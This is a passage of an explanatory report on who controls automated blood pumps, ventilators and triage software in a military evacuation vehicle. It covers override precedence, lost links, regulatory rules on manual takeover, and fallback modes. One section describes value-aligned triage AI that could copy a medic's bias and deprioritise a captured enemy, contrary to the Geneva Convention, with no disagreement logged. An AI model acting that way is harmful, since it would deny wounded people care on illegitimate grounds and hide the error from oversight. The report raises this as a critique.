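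If the person at the casualty has the final say, the pump runs at 10 mL per minute, which is correct if the medic is right about the air. However, breath sounds are hard to hear over an engine, and if the casualty is instead bleeding inside the chest, the medic has withheld needed blood. A physician who noticed that the flow had been climbing for half an hour can only object over the radio. The rule also needs to define "the person at the casualty", because that could be a rifleman holding a dressing while the medic treats someone else.

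The fourth rule lets anyone stop a treatment but only a few people increase it. Here the medic's 10 mL per minute wins because it is the lowest, and the physician could equally have stopped a transfusion that the medic had started. This suits a pump whose most likely serious error is giving too much. If the casualty is bleeding internally, though, the rule errs towards too little blood, just as the third rule does. It also assumes that stopping is safe, which is true of some treatments and not others. A workable version would define the safe change for each treatment, perhaps like this:

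| Treatment | Change that anyone may make | Change that needs authority |
|---|---|---|
| Blood or clear fluid | Slow or stop the flow | Exceed the approved volume |
| Norepinephrine | Hold the present dose | Stop abruptly, or exceed the approved range |
| Oxygen | Raise the flow for a few minutes | Lower the saturation target |
| Ventilation | Switch to breathing by hand with a bag | Turn off the ventilator with nobody ready to use a bag |

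Nobody has tested this arrangement, and none of the telemedicine trials compared precedence rules. For the vehicle, the third rule seems the best starting point when the medic and physician disagree, because the medic can examine the casualty directly and will still be there if the link fails. The physician should be able to alert the medic to an objection at once, and a large reduction in treatment should trigger a prompt for the medic to reconsider it after a few minutes.

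All four rules fail if the command reaches the wrong casualty. If two men in the vehicle are on identical pumps, a remote physician could increase the flow to the wrong man. AAMI wants remote operators to be able to see clearly which device they are controlling. The pump could also flash or sound when it receives a remote command, so that the medic knows which man's treatment is changing.

### An order cut off by a lost link

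Suppose the physician wants the pump to give the casualty 250 mL of blood quickly and then return to automatic control. They could send one command to raise the flow to 100 mL per minute and a second command two and a half minutes later to end it. If the link drops before the second command arrives and the medic is busy with the head injury, the pump keeps running. After ten minutes it has given 1,000 mL, roughly the two units that remained. If the physician instead sends a single order for 250 mL, the pump can complete it without further contact.

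The rules differ in who can cancel the order. If the highest rank prevails, the physician still outranks the medic even when unreachable, so authority has to pass to the medic once the link has been silent for a set time, such as 30 seconds. Under the other three rules, the medic can stop the flow immediately. When the link returns, the physician should see what has changed before asking for control, because taking it back automatically could undo several minutes of the medic's work.

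A lost link also leaves the physician unsure whether the order arrived. If they send it again, the casualty could get 500 mL. Giving each order its own number would let the pump detect the duplicate and ignore it.

Some devices already have a planned response to an interrupted command. *Rapid development of an integrated remote programming platform for neuromodulation systems* describes an implanted nerve stimulator for civilian patients that returns to a fail-safe program if the network drops while a clinician is reprogramming it. For the blood pump, an equivalent would be the last setting the medic approved. A factory default would be a poor substitute because it could replace a flow the medic had chosen for this casualty with a generic one. In laboratory tests, Zhang and colleagues found that the ventilator responded to some invalid remote commands by resetting its mode or settings to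 default values, and they suggested further study of whether that was safe.

### A junior medic locked out of a setting

A lockout is a technical barrier that prevents some users from changing a setting. Suppose the pump limits anyone logged in as a medic to 50 mL per minute, and only a physician can raise the limit. The chest casualty's dressing comes loose, he bleeds heavily, and his mean pressure falls to 40. The link is down. The medic knows the casualty needs blood faster and has a unit ready, but the pump will not go above 50.

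Under the first and fourth rules, the medic cannot raise the flow alone, because an increase needs someone more senior. If the latest command or the person with the casualty prevails, the medic can raise it, but the limit no longer protects against an inexperienced medic who increases the flow by mistake. The choice depends on which error is more likely and more harmful. For a casualty who is visibly bleeding to death, refusing the medic is probably worse.

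The lockout may not prevent the treatment, because the medic can disconnect the bag from the pump and squeeze the blood in by hand, at a rate that no device limits or records. An emergency release would be safer. After a second confirmation, it could let one 250 mL dose run above the usual rate, then restore the limit. A doctor could authorise this in advance through a standing protocol that applies only when there is no link. The release should also work for someone who isn't logged in, since the medic may be among the wounded.

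Lockouts can also restrict the remote physician. For example, a two-minute lock would prevent the physician from raising the pump's flow while the medic is putting a needle into the chest. The physician should still be able to stop the pump.

### The Army's comparison in a mock evacuation vehicle

The US Army Institute of Surgical Research (USAISR, 2026) designed an experiment that is close to the running case. It planned to have each medic complete three 30-minute scenarios in a confined, simulated evacuation vehicle at Fort Rucker, Alabama: one without support, one with a remote clinician who can manage the devices, and one with closed-loop control of fluids. Because every medic works under every condition (a crossover design), differences in skill between medics affect the results less.

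The researchers planned to measure how many tasks each medic completed, how long the tasks took, how quickly systolic pressure reached 100 mmHg, and how far it then strayed from that level. Medics would also rate their workload and trust in the technology. The recruitment flyer, USAISR's *Volunteers Wanted for Casualty Care Research* (2026), invited medics of all experience levels and offered training on a pump and a ventilator.

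The team aimed for nine participants in summer 2026 and a full report by the autumn, but no results had appeared by early December. The positive opinions, more efficient care and lower workload listed on the institute's poster are the team's expectations, based on earlier research with clinicians. The only trial run, in February 2026, used a member of the study team and produced no research data.

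Even good results would not settle who should have authority. Remote support and closed-loop control are tested in separate scenarios, so the physician and the controller never give conflicting commands to the same pump. The planned measures don't include how often disagreements occur or who was right. A sample of nine medics could reveal a large difference in workload, but it is too small to show how often a rare and dangerous conflict would occur.

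### Systems that share a medic's priorities

The opposite approach is to make disagreement less likely by building software that decides as the medic would. In the Moment, a DARPA research programme, pursued this aim for triage decisions that have more than one defensible answer. *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program*, by the programme's manager (Turek, 2024), defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate such decisions to an algorithm. The programme looked for the basis of that trust in human traits and values instead of technical measures such as error rate.

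McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, report results from 64 military medical participants. They had recruited 75, of whom 52 were combat medics, from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division. The participants first worked through scenarios that measured four priorities:

- Merit focus is how far a person ranks patients by their moral responsibility for what happened.
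- Affiliation focus is how far they favour patients from their own unit.
- Personal safety is how much weight they give to their own safety.
- Search or stay is whether they look for more casualties or keep treating the ones they have.

*ALIGN* (2025), which describes a software tool for this kind of work, gives an example of merit focus in which a language model has to choose between treating a thief and a person who tried to stop the thief. When a user sets the model to a high merit focus, it first treats the person who tried to stop the thief, because of that person's greater "moral merit".

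For each participant, the In the Moment team selected the AI settings closest to and furthest from that person's priorities. The participant then saw triage decisions from the aligned system, the misaligned one and an unadjusted baseline, and rated their trust in each. An alignment score measured how closely the decisions matched the participant's answers. Higher scores went with higher trust, but the correlation was modest, at 0.22 for single priorities and 0.23 for combinations, so alignment accounted for about 5% of the variation in trust.

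Participants who were willing to delegate chose the aligned system over the baseline in 85% of forced choices. This figure excludes people who did not want to delegate and compares two machines, so it does not show that 85% of medics would hand a decision to the aligned system instead of making it themselves.

Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) ran related trials in October 2025 at Merville Barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton. According to Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, the team measured participants' priorities in desktop scenarios and then in virtual reality. These included merit, affiliation, and how long and how well a patient might live after treatment. Participants then reviewed decisions by a supposed lead medic and said whether they would delegate to that person. The lead medic was an AI system that matched or contradicted their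 priorities, and the team told them so only afterwards. This kept prejudice against machines from affecting the answers, but the answers therefore don't show how far medics would trust a system they know is an AI. Dstl's March 2026 announcement gave no results.

### Why delegation does not show that a decision is right

The researchers designed the experiments to measure agreement. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) presents triage scenarios, often with no right answer, in which each option is labelled as high or low on some attribute. A model scores a point when its choice matches the priority the researchers gave it. This is a reasonable test for a real dilemma, and a medic may well prefer help from a system that shares their values. But the score doesn't measure whether the chosen patient was more likely to survive.

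In many triage decisions, one option is better than the others. Suppose a medic picks the right one of two casualties 70% of the time. A system that copies the medic perfectly always agrees with them and is also right 70% of the time. A second system is right 90% of the time, and its errors are independent of the medic's, so it agrees with the medic in 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66% of cases. The medic would probably trust the first system more, but in the 34% of cases where the medic and the second system disagree, the second system is right about four times out of five.

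Some priorities should not be copied at all. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order of treatment for the wounded. If the man with the head injury were a captured enemy, a medic with a strong affiliation focus might put him last, and a system aligned with that medic would recommend the same. The medic would have no reason to override the recommendation, so the log would record no disagreement.

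## What safety standards and regulators require of manual control

A company that wants to sell the pump in the vehicle has to convince a regulator that it is safe, which includes showing that a medic can take control of it. Most of the detail on how to do this comes from a voluntary engineering standard and non-binding guidance from FDA, the US regulator.

### Law, standards and advice

US law requires FDA's authorisation before a company sells a device like this pump, and federal quality rules require the company to control and document its design process. Since February 2026, those quality rules have incorporated ISO 13485, an international standard for quality management, which makes it binding on device makers. These rules don't specify how a medic should be able to stop a pump or what the pump should do after it is stopped.

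The main technical standard is IEC 60601-1-10, from the International Electrotechnical Commission. Its "shall" clauses bind only manufacturers who claim to comply with it. FDA recognises the standard, so manufacturers can cite conformity as evidence in an application, but they may also use an equivalent method. FDA's September 2023 guidance on closed-loop devices is even less binding. It uses "should" for recommendations, although FDA expects manufacturers to justify which of its points apply to their device.

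### What IEC 60601-1-10 requires

The edition that FDA cites, IEC (2020), combines the original 2007 text with amendments from 2013 and 2020. According to the Slovenian standards body's copy of the first edition, SIST (2008), the standard applies to linear, adaptive and fuzzy controllers and to neural networks, so it covers both the proportional-integral pump in the running example and the Army's fuzzy controller. If a type of device, such as a ventilator, has a more specific standard, that standard's requirements take priority.

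Most of IEC 60601-1-10 concerns how to develop a controller because, according to its introduction, ordinary methods of checking software may not be enough to keep risks acceptable under all clinical conditions. The manufacturer has to identify hazards, describe who will use the device and where, analyse what could disturb the control loop, and test the result. None of the standard's eight clauses is devoted to manual override, though it has requirements for fallback modes and alarms.

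Its most concrete help for a medic concerns the display. In the final draft of the 2020 amendment, IEC lists four current values that the user must be able to see:

- the target
- the controller's output, which for the pump is the flow
- the measured variable, here blood pressure
- any other patient measurement that the algorithm uses

The device must also be able to log these values. A medic who sees the flow on screen could spot an unexplained rise that may signal hidden bleeding, but the amendment does not specify which value should be most prominent.

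### FDA's advice on taking control

FDA's guidance covers the user in more detail. Entrance criteria are the information about the patient, the device and the surroundings that a controller needs before automatic treatment begins. For the pump, these might include a good pressure signal and the medic's confirmation that there is no sign of trapped air. Exit criteria are the information the device gives the user when automatic control ends. FDA wants the user to know enough about the patient and the device to continue treatment safely, so a beep and the word "manual" would not be enough. If the pump loses its sensor, for example, FDA suggests showing why the mode changed, how much the patient has received and how the vital signs have changed.

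FDA's guidance also recommends limits on the total dose a device can deliver, its highest and lowest rates, how quickly the rate can change and how far a reading may pass the target. One of its examples is an anaesthesia machine that never delivers a gas mixture with less than 21% oxygen, the level in ordinary air. A drug's approved label may give a maximum rate, but FDA gives none for blood in a casualty who is still bleeding, so the manufacturer has to choose one and justify it.

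Users should be able to tell which mode a device is in and when that mode changes. In the ReFit pig experiment, for example, a display of the current stage could have shown the operator that the algorithm would give no more blood.

FDA advises that when a device enters a fallback mode, nothing should impede the user from safely taking over. A pump that locked its keypad while restarting would go against this advice, and arguably so would one that demanded a password. FDA also asks designers to consider how quickly the user can react, whether they can reach the controls and what training they need. This advice assumes the user could do the job by hand, so it fits a blood pump much better than DARPA's planned surgical robot, whose medic could not finish the operation.

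If a device includes an alarm system, FDA advises the manufacturer to test it against a separate standard, IEC 60601-1-8. FDA also wants the device to notify the user when it enters a fallback mode or nears its limits, for instance when a pump has run at its maximum rate for longer than expected without reaching the target. A controller that masks a patient's decline can also keep the patient monitor's alarm from sounding, so FDA recommends showing current and past doses, with an alarm if necessary.

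Al-Faruque (2023), in *FDA updates physiologic closed-loop control final guidance with industry feedback*, reports that FDA added sensors that drift out of calibration to the list of risks in its final guidance at GE's request, and sensor failure at Medtronic's. FDA also suggested that some devices should monitor their sensors and switch to a backup or a fallback mode when one fails.

### Four hazards and a test of the user

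FDA names four ways in which automation can make users less able to intervene:

- Complacency is checking the device less often or less carefully because it seems reliable.
- Automation bias is believing what the device reports without verifying it.
- Loss of situational awareness is knowing less about the patient or the device because the device is making and carrying out the decisions.
- Skill degradation is a decline in the ability to decide and act, after a device has consistently done both. It is the same problem as deskilling.

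Complacency and automation bias are easy to confuse. A complacent medic doesn't look at the pump, while a medic with automation bias looks and believes a false reading. A louder alarm might help the complacent medic but not the one with automation bias. The FDA suggests letting trainees experience both problems and some device failures in practice sessions, so that they learn to question the device.

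If a fallback mode needs a response from the user, or the instructions tell users to recognise a dangerous condition and intervene, FDA recommends verifying that users can do so. The manufacturer should then supply test results showing that relying on the user is an adequate safeguard. This recommendation is demanding because users can miss problems even under easy conditions. In the ReFit study, researchers monitoring a single pig took 10 minutes to notice a loose cable.

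Such tests normally use simulation, but FDA warns that errors caused by automation may not be predictable until people use the device in realistic conditions, so it recommends that clinical studies record how users respond to faults. For earlier testing, FDA accepts computer models of patients, which can supplement or replace some animal and clinical studies. *A Lumped-Parameter Model of the Cardiovascular System Response* presents one for automated fluid resuscitation and cites concerns that such devices could give caregivers a false sense of security. A manufacturer can use a model to test the pump on thousands of virtual casualties, but will learn about the medic only if a person operates the pump. FDA's guidance also allows for this kind of test, with real hardware connected to a virtual patient, and a manufacturer could run it in a mock-up of the vehicle.

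FDA's guidance makes no specific recommendations on machine learning, but it asks manufacturers to discuss such designs with the agency and to describe the model, how they trained it and whether the training data represent the intended patients. Showing that the data are representative would be difficult for a battlefield pump, since most data on automatic resuscitation come from pigs and sheep. The guidance also makes no specific recommendations for clinical studies, because closed-loop devices differ so much. A manufacturer therefore can't learn from it how many casualties to enrol, or whether to compare the pump with a medic working alone.

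### Why a triage tablet is probably a medical device

Some advisory software escapes device regulation altogether. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software is not a medical device if it meets four criteria, which FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from sensors or laboratory tests.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a treatment guideline.
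3. It supports a health care professional's decision or makes recommendations to that person.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software.

The tablet in the vehicle fails the first criterion because it analyses a stream of vital signs. FDA treats a single blood pressure reading as medical information but a continuous series as a pattern. If the medic typed in one reading per casualty, the tablet might pass this criterion, but it would still fail the fourth. In FDA's view, software for critical, time-sensitive decisions cannot meet the fourth criterion because the user is unlikely to have time to review the software's reasoning.

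In one of its examples, FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against software that recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain, if the software meets the other criteria. The same software remains a regulated device if it advises on acute back pain from an injury that may need immediate treatment. Software that uses near real-time measurements to predict death in hospital and guide an immediate escalation of care is also a regulated device, and this is close to what the tablet does.

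The boundary is less clear in prolonged casualty care. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that FDA moved the time limit from the third criterion to the fourth but still hasn't settled when a decision counts as time-critical. Ranking four casualties for evacuation is surely time-critical, but choosing the next antibiotic in the twentieth hour of care may not be.

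The tablet can still be marketed if it is a medical device, but FDA can require evidence that it is safe and effective. FDA also says that automation bias increases when a decision is urgent, so a medic's approval is a weaker check when a good one is most needed. This weakens a common argument for recommend-and-wait, that a system is safe because a person makes the final decision.

FDA recommends that software seeking exemption from device regulation show users when data are missing, corrupted or unexpected. This would also be useful on a regulated triage tablet, which could then list a casualty as "no sensor data" instead of leaving them off the list.

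### The EU's human-oversight article

The European Union's AI Act is binding law. It requires high-risk AI systems to allow human oversight, as the European Commission's *Article 14* page explains. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) says that overseers should be able, among other things, to understand the system's capacities and limits and interpret its output. Under the article's wording, given on the website of the law firm Mishcon de Reya, they must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, and to interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it "to a halt in a safe state".

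That phrase leaves the designer with a difficult decision, because what is safe depends on the treatment. The same button might have to stop a blood transfusion but keep norepinephrine running at its current dose.

Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act focuses on the companies that provide AI systems and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Context matters in the vehicle, for example, where a warning in the manual will not give a medic with four casualties more time to check the pump.

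These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The law firm Freshfields says the duties will now apply to AI in products under EU medical device law from 2 August 2028. This may change again. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) describes a European Commission proposal of December 2025 that would make the medical device rules the primary framework for such products.

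The Act may not apply to the pump. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A pump that only armies use would therefore be exempt, but the Act would cover the same model when sold to civilian hospitals if it counts as AI. A simple proportional-integral formula might not count, because the Act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. IEC 60601-1-10, by contrast, covers closed-loop controllers whether or not they use AI.

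### How US military devices reach use

The US military has no general system of its own for approving medical devices, so a pump for medics normally needs the same FDA authorisation as one for hospitals. If the pump is substantially equivalent to a device already on the market, the manufacturer can seek 510(k) clearance. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can go through the De Novo process, and the highest-risk devices need premarket approval, which demands the strongest evidence. FDA's closed-loop guidance applies to all these routes but does not specify which one a given controller must take. Equipment for use on military aircraft must also pass airworthiness tests.

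Public Law 115-92, passed in December 2017, lets the Defense Department ask FDA to speed up the development and review of products for life-threatening conditions that troops face. It also widened emergency use authorisation, under which FDA can allow an unapproved product during a declared emergency. A military emergency previously had to involve a threat from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear agents, and the law added other agents that pose an imminent and specific threat to soldiers' lives. In July 2018, FDA used this power to let the military treat bleeding casualties with French freeze-dried plasma when ordinary plasma was unavailable or impractical.

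An automatic pump could in principle follow the same path. The standard of evidence is lower than for full approval. FDA must find that the product may be effective, that its known and potential benefits outweigh its risks, and that no adequate approved alternative is available. The last requirement could be an obstacle, because medics can already give blood by hand or with an ordinary pump. The Defense Department would have to argue that these methods are inadequate when one medic has several badly wounded casualties. FDA could make training or a medic's presence a condition of the emergency authorisation.

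The Defense Department does not appear to have a separate rule on human control of medical automation. Its best-known policy on autonomy, Directive 3000.09, concerns weapons, and the 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. The department's 2020 ethical principles for AI would cover an AI-based medical device. They call for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways, but don't address whether a medic must approve a dose or may override a remote physician.

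### The pump against the rules

A designer who followed both IEC 60601-1-10 and FDA's guidance would still have to settle most of the questions that matter in the vehicle:

| Subject | What the standard or guidance calls for | What the pump's designer must still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Starting | Enough information about the patient | Whether the medic must first rule out trapped air |
| Default | A description of the automated modes | Whether each dose waits for approval |
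| Limits | Bounds on rate and total dose | The numbers, and who may lift them |
| Display | Target, flow and pressure | Which figure a medic sees first from across the vehicle |
| Taking over | Nothing that impedes the user | Whether one tap stops the flow or holds it |
| Users | A statement of who will operate the device | Whether the medic or the remote physician prevails |
| User tests | Proof that users can respond | How many casualties the test medic is treating |

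The last decision can determine whether the pump passes. Suppose the designer accepts that a fault, such as a line slipping out of the vein, may waste at most 250 mL of blood, about half of what remains. At 100 mL per minute, the medic has two and a half minutes to notice and take over. If medics in a mock-up respond within one minute when they have one casualty and within four minutes when they have four, the pump passes the test with one casualty but fails the more realistic test with four, where it could waste 400 mL.

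Limiting the automatic flow to 50 mL per minute would allow five minutes, so the pump would pass both tests. But a casualty bleeding heavily would get blood at half the rate until the medic intervened. These figures are invented, but they show why a manufacturer can't set the dose limits first and test the medics afterwards.

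## Returning to manual care when a device fails, loses power or is jammed

When a fault forces a medic to take over from a pump, the medic may not have the working screen or the reason for acting that a medic who chooses to override it usually has. The medic must first work out what has failed. The treatment may have stopped, be running at the wrong rate, or be running normally with only the link to the remote physician lost.

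### Six kinds of failure

Felippe and colleagues sort the failures of automatic blood pressure systems into sensor faults, algorithm faults and faults in the connections between devices. A medic also needs to know whether the system has lost power or radio contact, because that determines what still works.

| Failure | Example in the vehicle | What still works | First check by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
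| Lost sensor signal | The cuff slips, or the pulse is too weak to read | Pump and software | Wrist pulse |
| Blocked or broken actuator | The line kinks or the pump motor jams | Pressure readings | The line, from bag to vein |
| Software fault | The screen freezes at a pressure of 66 | Perhaps the pump, at its last rate | Whether the reading ever changes |
| Flat battery | Pump and display go dark | Nothing on that battery | Breathing, then drug infusions |
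| Lost link | The remote physician's voice cuts out | Any treatment controlled on the device | Whether the device was waiting for an order |
| Electromagnetic interference | A strong radio field distorts a reading | Perhaps everything, but on false data | Counted pulse against displayed pulse |

A lost signal and a blocked line can look alike from across the vehicle because both set off an alarm on the same pump. If the signal is lost, the casualty still gets the displayed flow, but his blood pressure is unknown. When the line is blocked, the pressure reading is correct, but the displayed flow is not reaching him. The controller will probably have raised the flow rate to compensate, so the medic should turn it down before straightening the tube.

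A software fault can leave a pump following an old command. Felippe and colleagues recommend a "heartbeat" check, in which the parts of the system exchange regular messages and the pump enters a fallback mode when the messages stop. If messages are due every five seconds and the pump is set to allow two misses, it can sound an alarm within 15 seconds. Without such an alarm, the ReFit team took ten minutes to notice a loose cable.

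Sensor trouble is probably the most common of the six. Felippe and colleagues found that finger cuffs often caused interruptions in published patient studies, particularly with movement, shivering, swelling or poor blood flow to the hand. A cold casualty in shock in a moving vehicle may have most of these at once.

### What jamming cuts off

A jammer blocks a radio signal by transmitting noise on the same frequency. It can cut off a remote physician or software on a distant server, but it does not stop calculations inside the pump. Johnson says PACC-MAN's algorithms run entirely on the equipment beside the patient, with no cloud or outside link, so treatment can continue when communications fail.

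The monitor and pump are separate devices, so if the monitor sends its readings by radio, a jammer can break the control loop even though both are in the same vehicle. A cable avoids this problem, provided somebody secures it.

The jammer that disrupts a device may belong to the casualty's own side. In ArmyInform's *We need armored evacuation* (2025), a physician with Ukraine's 10th Mountain Assault Brigade says that medical companies fit their evacuation vehicles with electronic warfare systems. The Hospitalist's *Underground Hospitals* describes a Ukrainian hospital in steel bunkers that has electronic warfare equipment. A transmitter 2 metres from a sensor cable produces a field roughly ten times as strong as it would at 20 metres. A strong enough field can corrupt readings even in a fully wired device. FDA lists electromagnetic compatibility among the usual tests for medical devices,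 but a maker of military pumps would also need to test them beside the jammers that crews carry.

Losing the communications link can also leave a medic unable to get approval for a treatment. *Antibiotics, Sepsis, and Other Drugs*, part of a set of guidance on prolonged casualty care, says that drugs to raise blood pressure require either an approved protocol for the medic's role or approval by teleconsultation. That rule concerns sepsis, but a medic treating haemorrhagic shock could have the same problem. A medic who may enter a jammed area therefore needs an approved protocol before leaving.

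Evacuation robots are harder to plan for because nobody is on board to take over. Small Wars Journal (2025) reports that analogue radios leave ground robots highly vulnerable to jamming. Most units are trying to move to relayed networks with satellite links, which are costly, and one Ukrainian executive suggests trailing an optical fibre instead. Euromaidan Press' *Wounded warriors can wait months for evacuation* reports that most of the robots that carry wounded soldiers are built to haul supplies. If a pump fails on one of these robots, the pump's fallback mode is the only treatment the casualty will get until the robot arrives.

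### How long a casualty can go without treatment

A casualty who isn't breathing depends on the oxygen already in the lungs and blood. *Non-Invasive Positive Pressure Ventilation for Pre-Oxygenation of Critically Ill Patients Before Intubation* puts the lungs' store at about 450 mL on ordinary air and 3,000 mL after breathing pure oxygen, while a critically ill patient uses 250 to 300 mL a minute. At that rate, the lungs' store would last less than two minutes on air and 10 to 12 minutes after pure oxygen.

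The real limits are usually shorter because damaged lungs hold less oxygen and saturation drops before the store is empty. *Pre- and Apnoeic high flow oxygenation for RApid sequence intubation*, a trial protocol, cites an estimate that a moderately ill adult reaches 90% saturation in just under five minutes, and an adult weighing 127 kg in two and a half to three. Russotto and Sorbello (2025), in *Airway management in critically ill patients*, treat 90% as the critical level because saturation falls rapidly once below it. *SOLVe* reports that, in animal tests of a closed-loop ventilator, one 15-second disconnection lowered saturation to 85.6% and kept it below target for 100 seconds. After another disconnection, saturation recovered within ten seconds of reconnection.

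Norepinephrine allows even less time. Pfizer's label, *norepinephrine bitartrate injection, USP*, states that the drug's effect on blood pressure stops within one to two minutes of the infusion stopping, and warns that a sudden stop may cause marked hypotension. Yet NDCList's *FDA Label for Norepinephrine Bitartrate* recommends checking pressure only every five minutes once the dose is steady. If a pump stops silently just after a check, the drug's effect will have been gone for at least three minutes by the next check.

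Vasopressin, another drug that tightens the blood vessels, leaves the blood more slowly. *Incidence of hypotension according to the discontinuation order of vasopressors* (Freebairn and Hollander, 2019) gives its half-life as 30 minutes, compared with 2 to 6.8 minutes for norepinephrine. Five minutes after both infusions stop, about 89% of the vasopressin would remain, but only 18% to 60% of the norepinephrine.

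When the oxygen supply fails, a casualty who is still breathing breathes ordinary air. In *Time to Renitrogenation After Maximal Denitrogenation in Healthy Volunteers*, volunteers who had filled their lungs with oxygen lost at least half of that reserve within a minute of removing the device. How well a casualty copes after that depends on their lungs. Someone who needed 2 litres of oxygen a minute may manage for a while, but someone who needed 10 may deteriorate quickly.

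How long a casualty can go without fluid is the hardest time limit to estimate. The military's 10-1-2 timeline allows an hour to reach advanced resuscitation, and two of the three untreated pigs in the ReFit study died within an hour. A casualty whose bleeding has stopped may tolerate ten minutes without a pump, but one losing 100 mL a minute would lose a litre in that time.

These limits are useful only when compared with how fast a medic can act, which is poorly known. Felippe and colleagues note that studies often describe takeover delay in words instead of measuring it. The last column below therefore uses invented values. It assumes that an alarm sounds and that the medic needs one minute to leave another casualty, plus the time to do the task.

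| Treatment that stops | Time before likely harm | Time to notice and act |
|---|---|---|
| Ventilation, casualty not breathing | Under 2 minutes on air; perhaps 5 after extra oxygen; less with damaged lungs | 1¼ minutes to connect a breathing bag |
| Norepinephrine | 1–2 minutes | 4 minutes to set up another pump |
| Oxygen, casualty breathing | From about 1 minute, depending on the lungs | 1½ minutes to open a manual supply |
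| Blood or clear fluid | Minutes in heavy bleeding; tens of minutes if bleeding has stopped | 2 minutes to run the bag by hand |

On these figures, the medic cannot replace norepinephrine in time, so either the pump must keep delivering it through the fault or a second pump must be ready. The medic also has little time to spare when a ventilator fails. If no alarm sounded, a delay like the ten minutes in the ReFit test would be too long for a casualty who depended on norepinephrine or a ventilator.

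### Stop, hold, preset or simplify

A device that detects a fault can stop treatment, hold the last rate, move to a preset rate or switch to a simpler algorithm. The best choice depends on the treatment.

| Treatment | Stop | Hold the last rate | Move to a preset rate | Use a simpler algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood or fluid | Saves supplies but gives nothing to a casualty who is still bleeding | At 60 mL per minute, uses 600 mL in ten minutes | Limits waste if the total has a cap | Small doses guided by a cuff or pulse check |
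| Norepinephrine | Pressure may collapse | Usually best for a few minutes | May be far from this casualty's dose | Useful if a second pressure sensor works |
| Oxygen | Leaves the casualty on air | Reasonable, with a cap | May cut oxygen during a crisis | Small increases up to a cap |
| Ventilation | Death within minutes if the casualty cannot breathe | Works as an ordinary ventilator | Acceptable if set for this casualty | Adjusts breaths from airway pressure alone |

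Holding the last rate works only if that rate was sensible. A signal often deteriorates before it disappears, and the controller may already have reacted to false readings, as the SAVE-O2 AI device did with a sleeping patient. Holding the average rate from the previous few minutes, with an upper limit, would reduce this risk. Holding a ventilator's settings has little disadvantage, since the ACTiVE trial found no difference in survival between automated and conventional ventilation. But staff in that trial could change the settings for patients on conventional ventilation.

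A preset rate may not match what a patient needs. *Pulse oximetry signal loss during hypoxic episodes in preterm infants* (Langanky, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2024) analysed recordings from 24 babies on automatic oxygen control. When the device lost its signal, it returned to a backup oxygen level based largely on the baby's needs over the previous 15 minutes, and the baby had usually spent most of that time at normal saturation. The signal disappeared during 50 of 76 prolonged episodes of low oxygen, so the device often reduced a baby's oxygen when the baby needed more. In 88% of the signal losses, saturation was still below target when the signal returned.

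Episodes with signal loss lasted a median of 135 seconds, compared with 81 seconds for those without. The backup level may have prolonged them, but longer episodes also allow more time for a signal to fail. Langanky and colleagues suggest keeping the higher oxygen level during a loss, and perhaps raising it slightly, but had not tested either change. Adults with chest wounds may respond differently from babies born months early.

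Some evidence supports simpler algorithms when data are poor. Felippe and colleagues describe two controllers that treated low blood pressure in women having caesareans. The newer one gave doses faster when pressure was falling, but its typical error was 13.1%, compared with 9.5% for the older, simpler version. They suggest that the newer controller was reacting to noise in the finger-cuff signal.

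All of these options except stopping need power. If the device has only one battery, even a carefully designed fallback mode will stop working when that battery runs out.

### CRUISE and treatment without a measurement

CRUISE, Pittsburgh's successor to ReFit, includes a simpler backup algorithm of this kind. *A Closed Loop Resuscitation System Driven by Non-invasive Parameters Restores Perfusion* (Poropatich, 2026) describes a test of the system in pigs with cut livers, using a non-invasive monitor instead of a catheter in an artery. When the monitor detected no signal, the backup algorithm gave fluids and drugs to raise blood pressure until the signal returned, and then the main algorithm resumed.

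The backup started in every animal, on average 8.6 minutes after the injury, with a standard deviation of 6.2 minutes. The blood pressure signal was present for 94% of the whole resuscitation. The missing 6% matters more than its size suggests because severe low pressure is one cause of signal loss, so a medic can expect to lose the reading when a casualty is at their worst.

All the pigs recovered. They reached their target blood pressure in an average of 46.5 minutes, compared with 52 in an earlier study that used an arterial catheter. Lactate fell from a peak of 4.2 to 2.3 mmol per litre, a sign that the tissues were getting more oxygen. On average the pigs received 1,349 mL of fluid, 329 mL of blood and 115 micrograms of norepinephrine.

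These results are encouraging for monitoring without a catheter, but they don't isolate the effect of the backup, because no group of pigs had a device that stopped or held its last rate when the signal was lost. Poropatich does not report the number of animals or how much of the treatment the backup delivered. The researchers also packed the livers and closed the abdomens, which a medic could not do for a bleeding chest.

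The backup treats a missing signal as a sign of low blood pressure. In the laboratory that was probably right, because the researchers had just caused severe bleeding. In a vehicle, the cuff may just have slipped. If only four in ten signal losses came from low pressure and the backup gave 100 mL each time, 600 mL of every 1,000 mL would go to casualties whose pressure may be normal, and the vehicle has only two units of blood.

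Without a blood pressure reading, a backup also cannot use CoTCCC's limit of 100 mmHg systolic, the usual point to stop treatment. Treatment could then raise the pressure enough to reopen a wound.

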